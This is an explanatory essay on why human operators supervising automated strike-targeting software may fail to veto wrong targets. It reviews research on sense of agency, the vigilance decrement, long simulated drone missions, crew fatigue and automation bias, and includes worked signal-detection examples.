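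Suppose, using invented figures, that the real delay is 500 milliseconds. An operator who chose the action might estimate 400, and one who pressed the key because a computer had already chosen might estimate 470. The second operator shows 70 milliseconds less binding. Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency at all, and think it comes from believing that one event causes another.

Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied the method to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft that had to avoid others, with different levels of automation. When the automation did more of the work, participants judged the interval between the action and its result to be longer and reported feeling less in control. An operator who only confirms the software's choice of truck may likewise feel less like the author of the strike than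 one who found the truck unaided.

This measure is hard to apply to weapons. Binding experiments generally use delays of about a second or less, but a missile can take much longer to reach its target. Under management by exception, an operator who lets the countdown run out takes no action that could be timed, and a weak sense of agency would be most worrying in that case.

Agency is also not the same as moral feeling. A bully may feel fully in control without feeling guilty, while an operator who only confirmed the coordinates may feel partly responsible for a child's death for years afterwards. The 2019 Air Force survey covered this kind of shared responsibility, and the link between that feeling and PTSD symptoms suggests that a direct question can reveal something that the timing of a tone would miss.

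### What the measures leave out

Interviews and surveys come closest to measuring the human and moral weight that Taylor included in conative engagement, because they let researchers ask operators about the people on the screen. They are prone to the usual problems of memory and self-selection. Gal and colleagues also suspected that some operators feared exposure even in an anonymous survey, because the military community involved is so small. Direct observation helps a little. The researcher who wrote in The Psychologist watched over the shoulders of a pilot and sensor operator during two strikes, one of which killed one person and the other six. An observer can see a crew hesitate but cannot tell whether concern for the victims is the reason.

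None of these methods measures whether an operator, while deciding, appreciates what the particular strike would mean for the people it would kill and gives that due weight. Operators complete the Dundee questionnaire before or after the decision, and its questions are about the task. Binding can be measured at the time of the decision, but it concerns who caused the result. Interviewers do ask about the victims, but crew members answer knowing how the strike turned out and may misremember haste as doubt.

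A simulator could come closer to testing moral feeling if taking care conflicted with scoring well. The experimenter might show operators an ambiguous figure beside a truck, have a commander press for a quick answer, and offer a further check that would lose the operator a good rating. Operators who still made the check would be showing more than a wish to score well. Some might only be afraid of an inquiry, so the experimenter would have to remove that fear, perhaps by promising that no one would ever review the decision, before treating the check as a sign of moral feeling.

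## Why attention declines during long supervision

An operator who cares a great deal about who is in a truck can still fail to notice when the driver changes. Researchers began studying such failures during the Second World War, when Royal Air Force observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that might be German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a US National Academies report, the observers missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and clearly motivated.

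In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why attention declines during long periods of monitoring. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test. Mackworth projected a line like a clock hand onto a plain white background. It moved round in regular steps, imitating the sweep of a radar, and occasionally made a double jump. Participants watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a 15 per cent fall in detections over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

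People detect fewer signals or respond more slowly the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth also found clues to its cause, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

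### How general the decline is

According to *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, hundreds of laboratory studies have since repeated the finding, and the decline sometimes starts within five minutes. It occurs when people listen for sounds or feel for vibrations as well as when they watch a screen. Klein and Feltmate describe similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, which caffeine reduced in both. Dolphins, however, kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

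Attention does not always decline over time. The steep early drop is a group average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals often do not follow it. They also cite a study in which people's ability to spot signs of cancer in mammograms did not fall over time. Results are especially inconsistent for tasks that depend on meaning instead of appearance. In one experiment with pairs of digits, detection improved over time when the rule for a target was complicated. This matters for operators because deciding whether a truck is a proper target depends on meaning at least as much as on appearance.

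### Three changes that look like one

Operators' detection rate can fall for different reasons. In signal detection theory, they may lose sensitivity, or they may adopt a stricter criterion and so veto less readily. They may also have *lapses*, moments when they are not attending to the task at all.

Suppose Operator B, from the earlier example, vetoes only 32 of the 50 wrong strikes late in the watch, instead of 40. The number of right strikes B vetoes by mistake would depend on the cause of this drop.

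| What has changed in B | Wrong strikes vetoed, of 50 | Right strikes vetoed, of 950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 40 | 38 |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 32 | 97 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 32 | 12 |
| Lapses during a fifth of proposals | 32 | 30 |

The lapses are the easiest to misread. B judges as well as ever when looking at the screen, so an alarm would help B more than a sharper picture would. But applying the standard formulas to the last row makes sensitivity (d′) appear to fall from 2.6 to 2.2 and the criterion appear to become stricter, from 0.45 to 0.75.

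Psychologists have disagreed about the cause since 1963, when one team attributed the decline to a stricter criterion (people need more evidence before they report a target) and another to lower sensitivity (they become worse at telling targets from non-targets). By the late 1970s, most experiments had found a stricter criterion. Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. An operator makes that kind of comparison when judging whether a truck is the one seen that morning, unless a photograph of the earlier truck is displayed beside the video.

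A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that the loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. According to Klein and Feltmate, it covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of random variation, averaged 0.71 across conditions. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, whether or not people had to rely on memory.

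The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about an operator with a veto, because events in its studies came at a much faster pace. Only 26 of the conditions had a slow event rate, and "slow" in this research can mean 15 events a minute. The pace also affected the results. When people compared physical features from memory, the predicted drop was near zero at the slowest rates and about 1.0 at the fastest. For some other kinds of task, the drop became slightly smaller as the pace increased.

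In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact of how sensitivity is calculated. People in these experiments make very few false alarms. When they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms, already close to zero, barely can, so the calculated sensitivity falls too.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included the names of other animals, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline over time when the researchers counted every word, but not when they compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to the other animals. In both analyses, people still adopted a stricter criterion for responding.

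Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate partly agree with this criticism. They accept that floor effects and lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity, but object that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older research and drew their evidence from short, easy tasks.

Newer studies separate the causes by varying how obvious the target is. An operator with a strict criterion for vetoing allows strikes on doubtful trucks but still vetoes a strike on an ambulance, whereas an operator whose attention has lapsed misses the ambulance too. On a graph of responses against the strength of the evidence, a stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its maximum.

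McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 356 people, who had to report when two small marks were unusually far apart. The researchers showed the marks 40 times a minute in visual noise to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found that people's criterion became stricter and lapses became more frequent, but they also found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss, and traced that result to a badly specified model. A 2023 reanalysis of data from 553 people, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, also points to the criterion and lapses.

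In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) showed people images for a shorter or a longer time and required an answer to every one, so a missing answer could only mean a failure to respond. Over time, people's criterion became stricter and they failed to respond more often, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The missing responses did not account for the change in criterion.

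The evidence now favours a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and lapses of attention as the usual causes, at least in short laboratory tasks. These changes can be too small to matter. Gyles and colleagues had 180 people imagine they were guarding a computer network and judge, every second and a half, whether four numbers indicated an attack. Over 12 minutes, lapses rose from about 5 to 7 per cent of trials. But people also became better at estimating the average of the numbers, and their detection rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could have been due to chance.

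### Hard work, boredom or a better use of the mind

*Resource theory*, developed by Joel Warm and colleagues, holds that watching is hard work and drains a limited mental supply that only rest can restore. Attention should therefore decline faster when the task is harder. As support, Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, which would be surprising if they were merely half asleep. Helton and Russell (2015) add that the supply is specific to certain executive processes, not general willpower. An operator could therefore still be determined to watch the road but be less able to do so. The theory's weak point is that nobody has established what the supply consists of. Glucose and its stored form, glycogen, are candidates, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the evidence for them incomplete.

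According to *underload theory*, attention declines because watching demands too little of people, so they do it mindlessly or start thinking about something else. A more demanding task should then hold their attention better. Some experiments have found that it does, but others have found the opposite, as resource theory predicts. A compromise is that people do best at a moderate level of demand. One study found a decline under low and high demand but not under moderate demand, though later studies have not always replicated this result.

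People's minds wander more the longer a task lasts. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. The task paused 15 times for them to rate how far their attention had strayed, from 1 (completely on the task) to 5. The average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, while accuracy fell by about 7 per cent. Students whose mind-wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the two changes correlated at −0.48). This fits underload theory, but mind-wandering could also result from exhaustion. Students who reported more motivation had a smaller rise in mind-wandering but not a significantly smaller loss of accuracy.

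*Opportunity-cost* accounts treat the decline as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. An operator watching an empty road can't use that attention to plan a holiday or talk to a colleague, and these alternatives become more attractive as the watch continues without reward. According to Robert Hockey's related theory of effort regulation, fatigue develops when demands are high and people feel they lack control over what they are doing. On these accounts, people can still watch, so a good enough reason should keep them watching without a rest.

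Thomson, Besner and Smilek's *resource-control* theory combines parts of the others. Mental capacity stays constant, as in opportunity-cost accounts, and the mind wanders by default, as underload theory suggests. Keeping it on the task requires executive control, which weakens over time, so a growing share of capacity goes to unrelated thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues find the explanation of why control weakens rather abstract. The recent experiments that found no loss of sensitivity are also hard to reconcile with both this theory and resource theory, because if less and less capacity goes to the task, judgment should get worse even between lapses.

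A stricter criterion may need a separate explanation. People often begin a watch expecting more targets than there are, and respond less as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supported this idea. Such people respond less because they have updated a belief, not because they are tired or bored. An operator whose software is nearly always right could do the same.

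### A test of the theories

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) explain in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* how performance feedback can help to distinguish these theories. If watching drains a supply of attention, feedback might make people try harder and do better throughout, but their performance should still decline at the usual rate. If people divide a constant supply between the task and other thoughts, feedback could lead them to keep more of it on the task, and the decline should shrink.

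In the first experiment, 595 students watched for a zero among briefly flashed letters for nine minutes. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks, but only half learned their score. Sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.7 from the first block to the last without feedback, and by about 0.1 with it. A second experiment, which was twice as long and had 99 students, also found a smaller decline with feedback. In a third, with 281 students at a different university, feedback had no effect. Those students performed better overall, and the researchers suspected that differences in cognitive ability explained the result.

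The first two experiments are evidence against simple depletion, because the feedback group had no more rest than the other group. A defender of resource theory could reply that feedback helped people use their effort more efficiently. The researchers calculated sensitivity from hits and false alarms alone, so feedback may have prevented lapses instead of preserving the ability to tell a zero from a letter. Either way, a fixed drain on everyone's attention does not explain the results well.

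Researchers have not settled on one theory. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that the decline probably arises from several of these causes together, in proportions that vary with the person and the task. Their conclusion is more persuasive because Smilek helped originate resource-control theory, one of the competing theories.

### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

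Peter Hancock raised a more basic objection in 2013, calling the vigilance decrement *iatrogenic*, a medical word for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters cause the decline by making people watch a tedious display that they did not choose and cannot control. Someone watching birds for pleasure may stay alert all morning because they decide where to look and can leave when they like.

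Some evidence supports Hancock. People do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, and the mammogram readers who showed no decline had a serious reason to look carefully. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures happen outside the laboratory. Drivers supervising automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring have found the same decline.

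Hancock's objection and this reply are compatible. Automation can create the laboratory's conditions in real work by taking over the steering and searching and leaving a person to watch. An operator with a veto does not choose the road, the aircraft's route or when the software proposes a strike. If Hancock is right, the operator's attention still declines, but the decline is avoidable and the remedy is to change the job.

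### One decision after an hour's wait

Nearly all these experiments gave people something to judge every second or two, so applying the theories to an operator who waits an hour for one proposal is a long extrapolation. Still, the theories lead to different expectations.

| Theory | The operator after an hour | When the box appears | Who should do worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource theory | Worn out by watching | Looks at once, but judges less well | Someone who has examined every vehicle on a busy road |
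| Underload | Daydreaming | Slow to look, then judges normally | Someone watching an empty road |
| Opportunity cost | Attending to something more rewarding | Returns quickly if the decision seems to matter | Someone who expects the software to be right and has a phone to hand |
| Resource control | Still has the capacity, but struggles to direct it | Looks, but may drift off again while checking | Someone late in the watch whose mind wanders easily |

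Resource theory and underload theory disagree most clearly about how traffic on a watched road affects the operator. An experimenter could have some operators check vehicles on a busy road for an hour and others watch an empty one, then show both groups the same proposal. Resource theory predicts worse judgment after the busy road, while underload theory predicts a slower response after the empty one. The busy group would also get more practice during the hour, so the experimenter would need to train everyone thoroughly first.

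A box with a countdown is much easier to notice than the double jump of a clock hand that Mackworth's participants watched for. If the countdown lasts fifteen seconds, an operator whose attention lapses for a few seconds may still have time to veto, but after a long lapse the operator won't know enough about the truck to veto quickly. A stricter criterion, which makes the operator more reluctant to veto, would be harder to correct with an alarm than a lapse of attention. At one proposal an hour, an operator learns slowly how rarely the software is wrong, so this reluctance may build up over weeks of shifts instead of within a single watch.

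## What long simulated missions and crew studies found

An operator with a veto may watch for hours and make only one decision. Some researchers have recreated this pattern by having people supervise several simulated vehicles for two to four hours. Others have tested crews during real drone shifts. In simulations, the experimenters know which decisions are right because they planted the targets, but many participants are students and no lives are at stake. Crew studies test real operators, but they have measured reaction times, target detection and boredom, which are only indirect evidence about wrong strikes.

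### Four hours with little to do

Hart deliberately made the four-hour mission described earlier boring. Each of the 30 participants, 43 per cent of whom had military experience, supervised a boat, two surveillance aircraft and an armed helicopter. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Participants had only four targets to find, and the software made one available each hour so that nobody could finish early. It prompted them to consider a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They worked three to a room, with snacks, magazines, phones and a spare screen for the internet.

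Hart expected the three groups to be busy for about 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the mission, but busy time was similar in all three and averaged 11.4 per cent. The required work took less than 2 per cent of the mission, or about four and a half minutes. People spent another 23 minutes on work they created for themselves, such as extra searches and changes to the plan. Hart concluded that people want more work than such a job provides. Because the groups ended up about equally busy, the experiment is a poor test of whether frequent prompts keep an operator more involved.

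On average, participants spent 34 per cent of the time focused on the simulation, 22 per cent watching it while doing something else, and 44 per cent paying it no attention. Their usual distractions were phones, homework, email and books, and one person slept for nearly half an hour. The share of time spent focused fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. Hart interprets this as declining vigilance, but people may also have learned that the vehicles moved slowly and needed little watching.

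Mkrtchyan and colleagues found some support for this second explanation when they ran a similar mission with nine MIT students, who each completed two four-hour sessions. The students were less focused in the second session, and several said they now knew the system well enough to watch it less. But overall they were far more attentive than Hart's participants, focused for 64 per cent of the time and distracted for only 12 per cent. Most of them scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored, and they were paid $400 for the two sessions, compared with $125 for Hart's single session. Because these two small groups differed so much, Hart's 44 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often drone crews are distracted.

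Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues published the experiment as a journal article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). According to the abstract, reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, and so did people's ability to stay focused. Taken literally, this means people responded faster as they paid less attention, which appears contradictory.

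Both could be true. Hart's participants usually practised for only about ten minutes before the mission, so they probably got quicker with the controls as it went on. They could also answer the timed prompts without having watched the map. Alternatively, "decreased" may loosely mean that responses got worse, which would match the slowing in many vigilance experiments. If "decreased" is meant literally, this is another reason not to treat quick responses as evidence of engagement.

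### Doing well while distracted

Hart scored people on how many targets they found and destroyed, and how quickly. The score ran from 0 (best) to 8, and eight people were at least one standard deviation better than average.

| Place | Score | Focused | Watching while doing something else | Distracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
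| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Average of all 30 | | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who did not play video games and hardly spoke during the session. The runner-up spent about two hours of it in a political argument. This person looked back at the simulation about 42 times an hour during the argument, while the other debater used those pauses to look at a laptop and did not finish among the top eight. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. (Mkrtchyan and colleagues' figure of 45 per cent for the runner-up's distraction, mentioned earlier, is Hart's figure for focused attention, so they seem to have swapped the two.)

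Two of the top eight were distracted about 70 per cent of the time, and as a group the eight were hardly less distracted than everyone else. Across the experiment, more focused people tended to score better, but the correlation was moderate (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Six of the eight had military experience, compared with seven of the other 22. The difference might reflect training or the kind of person who joins the armed forces.

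The runner-up's method worked in a simulation where almost nothing happened quickly. Forty-two checks an hour is about one every 86 seconds. If the checks were brief and evenly spaced, an operator would miss about five in six silent 15-second countdowns. An alarm would get the operator's attention, but what the operator knew about the road could be more than a minute out of date.

The scores also did not count strikes on the wrong target, the error that matters most for a veto. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, participants used a colour code to label each target as hostile or friendly. Judging who is in a truck is much harder, and distraction may impair hard judgments more. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, an MIT doctoral thesis, tested a computer model of supervisors with little to do against data from a target-tracking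 experiment. Lower attention reduced performance more when the task was difficult.

Hart also compared the quiet mission with an earlier ten-minute version in which people were busy for 30 to 70 per cent of the time. The quiet mission produced both the best and the worst results. More than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody managed in the busy version, but five destroyed none. Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily harm performance. But the comparison is uneven, because the quiet mission had two hostile targets in four hours and the busy one had five in ten minutes. The spread of results is more informative, because it means a commander could not assume that someone who performs well on a busy mission will also cope with a quiet one.

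People who kept themselves busier found and destroyed targets faster. This is partly because Hart counted identifying targets and approving launches as busy time, so finding a target made a person busier. But the software tracked known targets less well when people interfered with its plans, and the busiest people answered questions about the state of the mission less accurately.

Cummings told MIT News that conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. Under management by exception, that hesitation could let a wrong strike go ahead.

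### Authorising strikes for two hours

An experiment sponsored by the US Air Force came closer to testing the veto, because it measured whether people made the right decision about each strike. After about an hour of training, 131 psychology students in Florida each supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. They had several minor jobs, such as answering chat messages, and two main ones.

In the harder main job, Weapon Release, the student had 20 seconds to open a still picture of several tanks and confirm or reverse the automation's recommendation to authorise or refuse a strike. The automation had put red boxes around the tanks it identified as enemy. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in their proportions and gun length. In the easier job, Image Analysis, the student had 30 seconds to check the automation's count of the green diamonds among other green shapes.

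There were 60 pictures of each kind, so a strike decision came up about every two minutes. That is far more often than on a quiet road but much less often than in most vigilance experiments. The automation's recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for about half of the students and 60 per cent for the rest.

The table gives the change in accuracy on Weapon Release since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. Changes of 0.47 or more were statistically significant.

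| Minutes into the mission | Automation 86.7% reliable | Automation 60% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With unreliable automation, accuracy held up for 45 minutes and then stayed below its starting level for an hour, while with reliable automation the later decline lasted only half an hour. On the easier counting job, students with reliable automation returned to their starting level in the second hour, and those with unreliable automation had only modest dips.

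Fatigue is unlikely to explain every drop in accuracy. Counting accuracy fell in both groups between 15 and 30 minutes, recovered, and fell again between 45 and 60 minutes, which would be a strange pattern for fatigue. Each student made only seven to nine strike decisions in a 15-minute period, so a few difficult pictures could lower everyone's strike accuracy and could account for the almost identical falls between 75 and 90 minutes. The gap between the groups in the next period is harder to explain that way, although the researchers acknowledge that the automation's reliability also varied somewhat between periods.

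Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes without any rest. Students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, and the researchers suggest that this prompted a final effort. If so, the students were still able to judge the tanks during the previous hour but were not trying as hard. They also left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes, which fits a loss of motivation. An operator on a long watch might make a similar effort as the relief crew arrives, but it would come too late to spot a truck that appeared an hour earlier.

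The students' ratings also fit this picture. On the Dundee questionnaire, their task engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations over the session, a very large drop, while their distress did not change significantly. They rated their workload at only 32 out of 100 with reliable automation and 40 with unreliable automation. They therefore did not need to be unhappy or overworked to disengage.

But task engagement did not predict who made accurate strike decisions in the second hour, while distress did. In the group with unreliable automation, more distressed students were less accurate, but in the group with reliable automation they tended to be more accurate. The students reported their distress after the mission, so in the unreliable group, doing badly may have caused it.

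The evidence on neglected pictures is less clear. The researchers write that distressed students left more pictures unopened in both jobs, but the coefficients in their table are negative, which would normally mean fewer. They also write that more engaged students left fewer pictures unopened in the counting job. This suggests that engagement had some bearing on performance, though it may have affected whether students opened a picture more than how well they judged it.

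### Agreeing less with the automation

On Weapon Release, students confirmed fewer of the automation's recommendations as the session went on, especially when the automation was unreliable. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed less often than it justified. The researchers had expected the opposite, that tired operators would save effort by approving whatever the software proposed. The counting job showed no clear trend.

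Less agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations that people reject are wrong. In the earlier example, Operators B and C both agreed with the automation less often than Operator A, but only B caught many of its errors. If the students had been checking more carefully, their agreement would have fallen and their accuracy would have risen, but for much of the second hour both were lower than at the start. When there are only two options, equal falls in agreement and accuracy mean that all the extra rejections were mistakes. The two measures did not move together closely enough to show that here, but there is little sign that the students caught more of the automation's errors. If the percentages include pictures that nobody opened, neglect alone would also have lowered both.

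The automation sometimes recommended against a strike, so a student who overruled it could be authorising one. The agreement rate combines these cases with refusals of recommended strikes, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean more vetoes. The two kinds of disagreement have opposite consequences for the people beside the tanks, because one authorises a strike and the other prevents it.

The researchers suggest that students came to see checking the automation as an extra job and stopped doing it, judging the pictures themselves instead. This is plausible, though the students with reliable automation would have done better to rely on it. Those with unreliable automation had another reason to agree with it less, since two in five of its recommendations were wrong. An earlier, much busier version of the simulation also led people to use the automation less, so tiredness is not the only possible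 cause.

The result is good evidence that long watches do not always lead to rubber-stamping. It is weaker evidence about software that is wrong once in several hundred proposals, because even the reliable automation was wrong about once in every eight recommendations. The students therefore kept seeing reasons to doubt it, unlike an operator who has seen no errors for a month.

### When noticing a threat lets the operator act

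Two shorter experiments suggest that attention may last longer when people can act on what they notice. In *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (2002), Gunn, Nelson and colleagues had people watch for threat warnings and, after detecting one, find the target by manual control. This represented an operator who has to switch quickly from supervising a vehicle to controlling it. People detected more threats when the warning was a difference in appearance. In the team's fuller 2005 version, detection of the warnings declined over a session of about 32 minutes.

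In a follow-up, *Detection-Action Linkage in Vigilance*, Parsons and colleagues (2007) let participants who detected a threat to the aircraft destroy it with the mouse. Detection no longer declined. One explanation is that people stay attentive when their attention has an effect. But in the experiment by Gunn and colleagues, detecting a threat also led to a further task, so having something to do afterwards can't be enough. Destroying the threat may have been more satisfying than starting a search for a target, or it may have made the link between noticing and acting clearer.

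It is uncertain whether a veto would have the same benefit. The participants in the follow-up acted to make something happen, whereas an operator who vetoes a strike prevents it and often gets no sign of whether that was right. Approving a strike has a much more visible result. If visible results keep people attentive, operators might find watching for targets more rewarding than watching for the software's mistakes.

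### Crews on real shifts

Real crews also report boredom. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a pilot of the Predator, an earlier armed American drone, who described 90 per cent of the job as "sheer boredom", including 12 hours spent watching a house and trying to stay awake until someone came out. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, told MIT News that attention to detail can disappear when boredom sets in and that missions can run for months without a day of rest.

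Tvaryanas (2006) reviewed the research for the US Air Force in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*. In a study of Predator crews, reaction times rose by 7.1 to 17.8 per cent over an eight-hour shift. The crews also had more lapses of attention and felt more tired and less alert. Ninety-two per cent reported "moderate" to "total" boredom.

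An increase of 17.8 per cent adds only about a third of a second to a two-second response, so the lapses are more worrying than the average slowing. In two studies of a simulated air traffic control task, people similarly took longer to notice aircraft on conflicting paths, and missed more of them, over just two hours. The researchers attributed this to lapses of attention rather than general fatigue.

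In a study of US Army drone crews, reaction times and the ability to detect and recognise targets became significantly worse at night on missions of eight to ten hours. Tvaryanas reports that they did not change at night on three-hour missions, so night work may do more harm when combined with long hours. The decline in recognition bears more directly on the operator's veto than slower reactions do, because an operator who cannot recognise a target cannot tell that the software has chosen the wrong one.

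Lack of sleep can affect an operator from the start of a shift. According to Tvaryanas, after 17 hours awake people do about as badly on tests of thinking and coordination as they would with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, which is over the legal driving limit in many countries. An operator who got up at seven in the morning and started a shift at ten that night would reach that point at midnight, though an experimenter who counted only time on the task would record two hours. Studies of 8-, 10- and 12-hour shifts also found more fatigue and poorer performance on the 12-hour shifts, and Tvaryanas suggests changing operators after six to ten hours. But each change requires a handover, and handovers have contributed to several drone accidents.

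Studies of students may exaggerate or understate the problem in real crews. Crews have more training, colleagues who may notice if they stop watching, and a strong reason to avoid a wrongful strike. But the students did the job for only a few hours, most of them just once, while crews do it for months or years, often at night. Neither training nor real stakes prevented boredom or slower reactions in the Predator crews. Real stakes might still make an operator examine a truck more carefully once the box appears, but a test of reaction time would not detect that.

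## Why attentive operators still approve wrong targets

Even ten minutes into a shift, an operator who is rested, attentive and badly wants to avoid killing the wrong people may still let a strike on the wrong truck go ahead. More sleep and shorter watches would not change the reasons. The software marks a target before the operator has formed a judgment, and the operator has only seconds to check a system that has usually been right before. Approving the strike takes one click, and under management by exception it goes ahead unless the operator intervenes.

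Psychologists use *complacency* to mean checking automation too little because it has worked well so far, and *automation bias* to mean giving its recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants, sometimes despite visible evidence against it. For example, a complacent operator might never open the photograph of the suspect, while an operator with automation bias might open it, see a different face from the driver's and decide that the photograph must be old.

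### Checking an answer instead of finding one

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain explain how a computer's recommendation changes an operator's work. The ladder, which the engineer Jens Rasmussen devised, sets out the steps of a decision. A person notices an alert, gathers information, works out what is there, weighs the options, predicts the consequences and then acts. A recommendation lets the operator skip some of these steps and decide sooner, but the operator then has to judge the recommendation without the knowledge that those steps would have produced.

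The label may also affect how the operator interprets what they see next. Cummings and colleagues describe *anchoring*, in which people start from an initial guess and adjust it too little, and *confirmation bias*, in which they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An operator who sees the word "target" on the screen can mistake a man loading pipes for one loading a mortar.

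Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. Management by exception blurs this division, because an operator can follow a wrong recommendation by doing nothing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Letting a countdown run out may therefore feel less like killing than pressing "approve" does. If so, management by exception makes a wrong strike less troubling to the operator as well as easier to miss, though this is an extrapolation from research on other kinds of decision.

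### When the software is usually right

An unbiased operator can still approve a wrong target. In the earlier example, the software proposed 1,000 strikes and 50 were wrong. An operator who knew this would put the odds that the proposal was right at 950 to 50, or 19 to 1, before looking at the truck. Evidence against the proposal has to outweigh those odds to make it more likely wrong than right.

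The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it turns up with wrong proposals than with right ones. An ideal observer, who minimises the total cost of mistakes, vetoes when

strength of evidence > (right proposals / wrong proposals) × (cost of a needless veto / cost of passing a wrong strike)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the evidence must be stronger than 19 to 1.

Suppose the file lists a roof rack on the suspect's truck, but this truck has none. People take roof racks off, so such a mismatch occurs in 6 per cent of right proposals, but it is ten times as common in wrong ones, at 60 per cent. Of the 1,000 proposals, 57 right ones and 30 wrong ones have a mismatch, so the chance that this proposal is wrong rises from 5 to 34 per cent. If wrongly approving a strike and wrongly stopping one are equally bad, the ideal observer still lets the strike go ahead. About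 one such strike in three hits the wrong truck, even though the observer's attention and reasoning are sound.

The problem is the assumption that a wrong strike and a needless veto are equally bad. In the roof-rack case, a veto becomes the better choice once a wrong strike counts as about twice as bad as a needless veto. A wrong strike must count as 19 times as bad before even the slightest evidence that the target is wrong justifies a veto. At that ratio, and with unchanged sensitivity, Operator B from the earlier example would stop 45 of the 50 wrong strikes and 93 of the 950 right ones.

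In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) examined American policy documents from 2012 to 2018 and found no specific guidelines on how an operator should carry out an override. They also quote an American delegation's statement that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgment. That is fair, but a long run of approvals isn't necessarily reflexive, since the operator may have found no evidence strong enough for a veto.

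With better software, an operator needs even stronger evidence to justify a veto. The next table holds Operator B's sensitivity constant and treats a wrong strike as six times as bad as a needless veto, which is roughly the ratio implied by B's original criterion.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Evidence B needs for a veto | Share of wrong strikes B stops | Wrong strikes that go ahead, per 10,000 proposals |
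| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 to 1 | 80% | 100 |
| 1% | 17 to 1 | 58% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 167 to 1 | 25% | 8 |

As the software improves, fewer wrong strikes go ahead, so the people on the road are safer overall. But B vetoes a smaller share of the remaining errors, even though B is awake, skilled and calculating perfectly. With the best software, B misses three out of four errors.

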